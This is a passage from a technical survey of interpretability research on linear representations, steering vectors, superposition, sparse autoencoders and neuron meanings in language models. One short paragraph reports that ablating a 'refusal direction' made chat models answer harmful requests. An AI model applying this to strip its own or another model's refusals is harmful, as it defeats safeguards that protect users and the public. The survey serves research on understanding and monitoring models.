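Steering needs a different vector, $s$. Adding $s$ to $\lambda$ changes the log-odds for gender in proportion to $s \cdot g$ and for French in proportion to $s \cdot f$, where $f$ is the direction for French. To change only gender, $s \cdot g$ must be positive and $s \cdot f$ must be zero. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $f = (1, 1)$. Adding $g$ makes the output more female and more French, but adding $(1, -1)$ changes only gender.

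Finding $s$ this way would require knowing every other concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues instead look for a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular. They use

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v, \qquad s = \Sigma^{-1} g$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the whole vocabulary. The formula assumes that learning that a random vocabulary word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In the example, a covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) gives $s = (1, -1)$, as required. Ordinary angles won't do, because training doesn't determine them. One can multiply all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix and compensate in the activations, which leaves every probability unchanged but alters the angles. The causal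 inner product isn't unique either; this formula is the simplest of a family that meets the requirement.

In LLaMA-2, a 2023 model from Meta, word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts aligned with their concept's average direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the male–female direction did not. When the prompt was "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

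This success is partly a result of algebra. Only the unembedding separates the final activation from the output, so if the word pairs line up, steering more or less has to work. Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but the forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that this happens practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The alignment of the word pairs is more informative, but it concerns only the last layer.

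### Computing a direction from averages

In earlier layers, researchers usually compute a direction from the activations themselves. They collect texts with and without the concept and subtract one average from the other:

$$d = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{French}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{English})$$

Suppose two French passages have activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and their English versions have activations (0, 2) and (2, 0). The French average is (4, 5) and the English average is (1, 1), so their difference is $d = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. To classify a passage, we subtract the overall average, (2.5, 3), from its activation and take the dot product with $d/5 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The French passages score 2.7 and 2.3, and the English ones score −2.3 and −2.7.

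Steering adds $d$, which turns the English activation (0, 2) into the French activation (3, 6). Ablation removes each activation's component along $d$, after which all four passages score the same. Steering works perfectly here only because the numbers satisfy additivity. The difference of means also includes whatever else distinguishes the two sets, so if the French passages were mostly recipes, $d$ would be partly a recipe direction.

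### Refusal, places and truth

Arditi and colleagues (2024) took chat models' mean activation on harmful requests and subtracted their mean activation on harmless ones. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that Arditi and colleagues used the resulting vector in two ways. Adding it to activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing the component along it made them answer harmful ones. This is evidence that the models use the direction.

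Probes for places and dates predict a number instead of a category. According to Lee and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that LLaMA-2 and Pythia models linearly represent the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. The probes' performance levelled off about halfway through the layers. As with any probe, these results don't show whether the models use the information.

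Linear representations of truth appear less stable. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, yes-or-no questions, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. A linear probe cleanly separated true from false answers to new questions. But when the user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few inverted answers, the probe classified false answers as true, apparently because it had learned which answer was expected.

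Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it couldn't succeed by tracking the expected answer. They then replayed a published conversation in which another model discussed its own consciousness. Scores for basic science questions changed little, but scores for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed, so that the probe classified "yes" as true. A real conversation with Gemma had a similar effect, while a story clearly framed as science fiction had much less effect.

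The same direction still separates the answers after these reversals, so they are consistent with a linear representation, but they cast doubt on the label "truth". The direction might instead encode what the model's current character would assert, which in ordinary contexts is usually the truth. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

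### When steering fails

Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors often work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs, and that some behaviours don't respond at all. If a behaviour had one direction, adding that direction should push every input the same way. In tests on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that the unreliable behaviours often have non-linear representations, which no single vector can approximate well.

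But a direction may exist and the average may simply miss it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how quickly a model's preference for the target answer rose as they added more of a steering vector. They compared this slope with a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert d \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

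which divides the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance within the two sets. In the French example it is 25/(2 + 2) = 6.25. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated with steerability at $r = 0.76$.

They then made artificial activations by adding random features to a known concept direction. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the difference of means recovered the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), and only weakly with how many other features were active (−0.33). The estimate could be poor even though the concept was linear by construction, so unreliable steering is rather weak evidence against linearity. The results on real models are correlational, so they don't establish which explanation is right.

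Braun also found that seven types of prompt produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which makes it hard to speak of a single direction for a behaviour.

### Three digits, three fingers

A more direct test is to compute a direction in one setting and check whether it holds in another. Sonthalia and colleagues did this for ten concepts in 46 image models. For the change from two to three, the settings were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-generated objects. Real images rarely differ in only one respect, so within each setting the researchers paired images of "two" with images of "three" in the way that minimized the total distance between paired activations.

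They then measured the cosine between each pair's shift and the average shift of either the other pairs in the same setting or the pairs in a different setting. A cosine of 1 means the two shifts point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the alignment was significantly better than for random pairs.

| Change | Within a setting | Between settings |
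|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten concepts | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Many models seem to have a separate direction for "one more" in each setting, which Sonthalia and colleagues call fragmented linearity. The reason is that a handwritten 3 looks nothing like three raised fingers, whereas a horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch. This fragmentation resembles the first row of the toy example, where football reports and recipes shift in different directions.

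Models with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have more consistent directions across settings. In CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, all 12 comparisons across settings for "two to three" were above chance, compared with 4 of 12 in a model trained on labelled images. But the similarity across settings was still weak, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.29 in CLIP, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within settings. Imperfect pairing presumably lowers all of these cosines, but it doesn't obviously explain why they are so much lower across settings.

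### Whether the hypothesis can be wrong

In their survey, Lee and colleagues ask whether the "linear representation hypothesis" is a scientific hypothesis at all. They counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. If it means that all features are linear, it is false, because language models represent days of the week in a circle, for example. No counterexample can refute the weaker reading, that some features are linear, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the linear ones.

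They therefore want each claim to specify the model $M$, the layer $\ell$, the feature $y$ and the distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights $W$ and constants $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{loss}\big(W h_M^{(\ell)}(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. A claim that the model uses the feature needs a separate test, in which an intervention changes the output as predicted.

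The evidence supports this demand for specificity. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe can detect whether a piece is "mine" but not whether it is "black". Gemma's truth direction works on ordinary questions but reverses on some questions after a conversation about consciousness. However, a claim this specific is not evidence about other concepts or models, and researchers often cite the linear representation hypothesis to justify using linear methods on untested features.

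Yao and colleagues raise the separate problem that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. At the last layer, one could multiply the first number in every activation by ten and divide the matching unembedding entries by ten without changing any output. The steering vector from English to French, (3, 4), would become (30, 4), while a probe with weights (3, 4) would need weights (0.3, 4) to give the same readings. The two vectors were identical before the rescaling, but their cosine would now be 0.21. Such rescaling can change whether the probe and the steering vector point the same way, but not whether a linear probe can read the concept.

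Yao and colleagues object to treating the two refusal experiments as evidence for a single object, because the effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while removing a direction doesn't involve length. The results of both experiments can be correct and still support different claims.

One reply is that a trained network has only one set of coordinates, so its angles are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that more general conclusions require showing that the angles are stable across training runs. In a small study, *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning. A linear probe separated reasoning prompts from factual questions perfectly in both models, even though the difference-of-means direction had rotated substantially, with an average cosine of only 0.453 between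 the old and new directions. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts did almost as well as the probe, so the direction may have reflected vocabulary.

### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive linearity from next-word prediction. Their first argument assumes that, in contexts that reveal nothing about gender, the model has learned that the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man". Each log-odds is the dot product of the context's activation with the difference between two word vectors, so $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ have the same dot product with every such activation. The two differences must therefore be identical within the space that those activations span. Jiang and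 colleagues acknowledge that equal odds are a strong assumption for real text.

The second argument doesn't assume equal odds. When the context reveals gender, training pushes the probability of the wrong word towards zero. This amounts to a two-class classification problem, in which gradient descent, the standard training method, approaches the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every word pair, so the cosine between the pairs' differences approaches 1. The proof uses a simplified loss and only two contexts, whose activations stay fixed. The model behind both arguments also assumes that concepts are binary and that each word reveals the value of every concept.

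Simulations based on that model produced linear representations, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed some of its predictions in LLaMA-2. But the theory covers only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations, and the most effective steering, in the middle layers. An informal explanation that does apply to the middle layers is that linear information takes little computation to retrieve, since neurons and attention heads begin by computing weighted sums. Lee and colleagues call this explanation largely speculative.

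Training data may help explain which relations are linear. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on GPT-J and OLMo, in which a linear map from the first item of a pair to the second worked for relations such as country to capital but not for ones such as company to chief executive. The linear relations were those whose pairs often occurred together in the training data. Earlier work had found that models learned both kinds of fact well, so poor learning of the facts doesn't explain the difference.

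Co-occurrence might also produce a truth direction, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. That would fit the reversals in Gemma, where a conversation full of unusual claims made related claims score as true. It would also fit the image models, because digits and raised fingers seldom appear in the same picture, but captions use the word "three" for both. But CLIP and the model trained on labels also learned from different images, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the captions.

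## Storing more concepts than there are neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more concepts than their activations have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little, and they tolerate the errors that result. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 concepts, and ordinary text involves far more people, places, chemicals and turns of phrase than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form, which rests on three premises.

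The first is that there are more features useful for predicting text than the network has dimensions. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses.

The second premise is that features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs. For example, most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King or help describe music. Two given features are therefore rarely active together.

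The third is that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number of exactly perpendicular directions only equals the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a standard probability bound guarantees more than 25,000 directions with all pairwise cosines between −0.1 and 0.1. If we allow cosines between −0.2 and 0.2, it guarantees more than $10^{17}$.

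Together, the premises imply that superposition would be worthwhile, but not that trained networks use it. The usual evidence that they do is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons also look polysemantic when features are perpendicular to each other but not lined up with the neurons. Some researchers think superposition is the wrong explanation altogether.

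### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training can produce superposition at all. Their toy model receives a list of $n$ feature values $x$, compresses it to a shorter vector $h$, and tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $I_i$ is the weight given to errors on that feature. The network recovers feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$, adding a bias, and replacing negative results with zero.

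When the network had two dimensions for five features, the number it stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was zero. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

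In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of about 0.31. The others are 144° apart, with a cosine of about −0.81. If the vectors have length 1 and the bias is zero, the network recovers these values:

| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
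| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the two large negative errors, which reduces the total squared error from 1.5 to 0.19. Storing two features perfectly and ignoring the other three gives an average error of 0.6, the lowest a purely linear network can achieve when the features matter equally. Superposition therefore does better than storing only two features because of the ReLU's nonlinearity.

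Training can also remove the two remaining errors of 0.31. If the vectors have length 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, the network recovers 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. However, weak features then come out too weak, with a value of 0.5 coming back as 0.28.

When two features are active, the result depends on which two. If they are features 1 and 2, the network recovers both with values that are somewhat too high. If they are features 1 and 3, their vectors add up to one that points exactly along feature 2, so the network mostly recovers feature 2, which isn't active. A better decoder wouldn't help, because feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62 produces the same $h$. This way of storing features works only because such collisions are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, and two or more on about 2%.

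Elhage and colleagues found that training also arranges the features to limit interference between them. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions where possible, and features that never occur together get opposite ones. If there are still too many features, the network drops some. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a follow-up in which all features are equally important, calls this partial superposition, and uses "full superposition" for networks that represent every feature.

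The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. But the researchers chose the features, made them sparse, and trained the network to recover each one. They write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### How many features fit

How many features $d$ dimensions can hold depends on how the network reads them back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a classical result says that about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. If each feature must be readable by a linear probe, they prove that

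$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \;\lesssim\; d \;\lesssim\; k^2 \log m$$

where the left side is necessary and the right side sufficient, up to constants that depend on the permitted error. The square comes from adding up interference. To keep the total error from $k$ active features below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to keep each overlap below $\varepsilon/k$, and halving the typical overlap between random directions takes four times as many dimensions. So ten times as many active features require roughly a hundred times as many dimensions with linear probes, and about ten times as many without that restriction. In both cases, the number of features can still grow exponentially with $d$.

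Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to each probe barely raises the limit. This is compatible with the ReLU being decisive in the toy model, because the theorem requires every combination of $k$ features to be readable. The toy model's loss is an average, which can be low even if the network fails on features 1 and 3.

A network must also compute with the features it stores, which is harder than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of features, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Doubling the neurons thus raises the limit about fourfold, while doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features that can be stored. The exact counts also depend on details such as the bias. In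 the limit that *The Ball and the Box* (2026) studies, a layer that detects when several features are all present can handle $m$ features with one choice of bias but only $m^{1/4}$ with the bias at the midpoint, which would reduce a million features to about 32.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, one could try to recover them from its activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained for this purpose. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

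$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of non-negative numbers. Each number belongs to one entry in the SAE's dictionary, and each entry has a direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large values of $z$, so that most are zero. Researchers fix the length of the directions because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the numbers smaller.

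The penalty makes the SAE underestimate even features that it has identified correctly. If $h$ is exactly one dictionary direction, the SAE minimises $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = 1 - \lambda/2$ instead of 1. Later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry and leaves values above it unchanged.

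The entries come out of training without labels. To label one, researchers read the passages on which it is most active, or have a language model read them and write a description. They can then score the description by how well it predicts whether the entry is active on new text.

Finding a convincing pattern in the passages that score highest along a direction is weak evidence that the network uses that direction. In a 2021 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that scored highest along directions in BERT. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

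### Dictionaries for production models

SAEs reached production models in 2024, when OpenAI applied them to GPT-4 and Anthropic to Claude 3 Sonnet. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Sonnet, the largest with 33.5 million entries. Shi and colleagues report that some entries responded to security flaws in code, and others to sycophancy, deception or power-seeking. Setting an entry to a chosen value changed the model's output in line with the entry's description. In the best-known case, amplifying an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude mention the bridge in its answers.

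These were selected successes, and the strength of each edit was tuned by hand. Templeton and colleagues expected the model to have orders of magnitude more features than the dictionaries contained. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but even much larger ones may leave some unexplained. For Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fitted curve that levels off with about 19% of the variance unexplained, although this extrapolates well beyond the dictionary sizes tested. The J-space swaps in Sonnet 4.5 also showed that variance does not measure importance.

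### Entries that split, fall silent or combine

A larger SAE's dictionary often doesn't keep all the entries of a smaller one. If SAEs recover a network's own features, it should keep them and add new ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a larger SAE replaced an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, with separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

Such feature splitting could reveal finer distinctions in the model, but the loss can also cause it. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two features, each surrounded by random noise. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two entries.

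In feature absorption, a general entry stops responding in exactly the cases that a more specific entry covers. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions $w_S$ for "starts with S" and $w_{\text{short}}$ for the word "short", and its activation on "short" is $w_S + w_{\text{short}}$. If the dictionary has one entry for each direction, both must be active on this word, for a penalty of 2. But the SAE can change the direction of the second entry to $w_S + w_{\text{short}}$ and leave the entry for S inactive. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to 1, or to 1.41 if all directions must have length 1. The entry for S now looks precise because every word that activates it starts with S, but it no longer activates on "short".

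Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. One entry detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". Ablating a different entry, specific to "short", reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities), while ablating any other entry had an effect of less than 0.5. Across the dictionaries they tested, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity.

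One fix is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested dolls. Its first few entries must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on. The early entries therefore have to stay general. Shi and colleagues note that this imposes a hierarchy in advance and doesn't show that the model uses one.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that large dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine entries, one for each coloured shape, only one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even though it contains no new information.

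To test whether real entries are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. With 2,304 entries, it explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions, using about four entries for each. It broke an entry for Einstein into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second SAE used only the dictionary's directions, however, so this doesn't show that GPT-2 itself assembles Einstein from those parts. They also added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Entries unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. They conclude that there may be no single correct dictionary size and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

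*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is the most direct reply. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed features, and proves that an SAE with the right sparsity then recovers the most common features first, with larger SAEs adding rarer ones. Splitting should therefore be temporary. If a general entry disappears as the dictionary grows, it should return when the dictionary grows further.

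They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for uses such as search, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries, about 70% of the entries had a match in every larger dictionary. In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, SAEs recovered the general and specific levels best at the two largest sizes. Some general entries did disappear and return. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their entries, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method.

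The result makes it hard to argue that larger dictionaries only split features more finely. It doesn't refute Leask and colleagues, because the theory requires the right level of sparsity, and stronger pressure towards sparsity favours an entry for "blue square". It is also not yet known whether models that generate text behave the same way.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

An SAE starts with random weights, and different starting weights can lead it to learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights and matched up their entries as closely as possible. They counted an entry as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match in both the encoder and the decoder. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries for Pythia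 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 entries. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other dictionary, and some of those had convincing descriptions.

The instability depends on the dictionary's design. Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement between two small dictionaries for GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose later confirmed that smaller dictionaries, and those using ReLU with a sparsity penalty, agree more than large TopK ones.

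Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable entries did less harm to the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable entries were more likely to concern fragments of words and less likely to concern phrases.

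The unstable entries differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. The main directions of variation among the unstable entries in one run also accounted well for those in other runs. Similarly, people can draw different pairs of axes on the same flat sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A concept laid out along a curve might well cause the same instability, because a dictionary can break the curve into pieces in many ways.

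The unstable entries in GPT-2 spread over an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions. This is a much looser constraint than the plane in the artificial data, so the shared region supports only limited conclusions.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable entries than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations almost as well. Longer training alone doesn't achieve this, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

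### Random networks and simple baselines

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it has no learned features to find. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers still produced entries with plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a random GPT-2 and also found high scores for the descriptions. However, almost none of the entries were stable, while SAEs trained on the trained GPT-2 had a large stable group. Testing whether entries are reproducible can therefore reveal a failure that isn't apparent from their descriptions.

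A related control uses a trained target model but limits how much the SAE can learn. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Some tests of control over specific tasks did distinguish the two, so the result is stronger evidence against those evaluations than against SAEs in general.

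Even a genuine feature may be less useful than a simpler tool. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models. Linear probes and differences of means detected the concepts better than SAE entries. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it read, followed the instruction and included the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero. SAEs steered worse than simple baselines, and prompting did best.

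Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that many of the entries had the wrong labels. They matched entries to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. With these labels, SAE steering on several sites came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but prompting was still better. The results show that a poor label can make a usable entry look useless. The comparison favours SAEs somewhat, though, because AxBench fixed its concepts beforehand, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts the SAE captured best and tuned the steering strength for each.

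The quality of the labels doesn't explain every weak result. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested probes built on SAE entries in settings that might have favored them, such as those with little data or unreliable labels. According to Shi and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression was better on average in every setting. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results with SAEs in 2025. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. Anthropic's circuits researchers had meanwhile turned to transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer computes.

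Unlike the baselines, SAEs don't need someone to name the concept first. Anthropic still used them for this reason in 2026 to look for unexpected features in transcripts where a model had behaved worryingly, including in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. But even a short transcript can activate thousands of entries, many of them about syntax. To reduce the number, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9, the ordinary SAE's strongest entries were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest entry was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the new entries to be the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for picking out the right turn from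 ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary entries, because they lose the specific words.

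## Whether individual neurons have readable meanings

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers thought a model's own neurons were too muddled to study. Some early examples of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues contrast such cases with an ideal image classifier, in which each neuron responds to only one visual feature, such as the colour red. In 2026 several groups reported that neurons in modern language models come much closer to this ideal than most researchers had assumed. Others think these reports overstate how close the neurons come.

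Part of the disagreement is about how to count a neuron's meanings. If a neuron responds to the same idiom in English and French, we could reasonably count one meaning or two. The count also depends on whether we include weak activations, and on whether we judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds to the residual stream.

### Inputs, outputs and signs

In most recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, a gate $g$ and a second sum $u$, and combines them:

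$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed output vector $w$ to the residual stream. SiLU leaves a large positive gate value almost unchanged and brings a large negative one close to zero, so the neuron can respond strongly with either a positive or a negative sign.

| Gate $g$ | Second sum $u$ | Activation $a$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
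| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Adds $w$ strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Subtracts $w$ strongly |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Almost none |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | Almost none |

When the gate is open, $a$ is roughly $gu$, which equals $\frac{1}{4}[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2]$. Strong positive activations therefore depend mainly on $u+g$, and strong negative ones on $u-g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that the two input directions are nearly perpendicular, and they treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. If researchers examine positive and negative activations together, a neuron with one meaning for each sign may seem to mix unrelated meanings.

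Whether a neuron seems to have a readable meaning can also depend on whether we look at its inputs or its output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pushes the model towards "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron's output has a single meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that an automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John".

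Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by their outputs, which they read with the J-lens. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This standard is easier to meet than it may sound, because a neuron's output vector stays the same even when very different texts activate it. The J-lens also tends to miss concepts without a single-token name, so it may miss some mixtures. Still, later layers receive only the neuron's output, so it is the natural thing to examine when tracing a computation. Someone using the "John" neuron to detect password cracking would care about its inputs, because questions about the Bible would activate it too.

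### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known early evidence against each neuron having a single meaning came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this as a sign of superposition, meaning that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

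Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model out of 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

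Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread InceptionV1. A hidden code for "car" would be useful only if something later decoded it, and Cammarata found no neuron that decodes that combination of dog neurons. Cammarata also knows of no published second circuit of this kind. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

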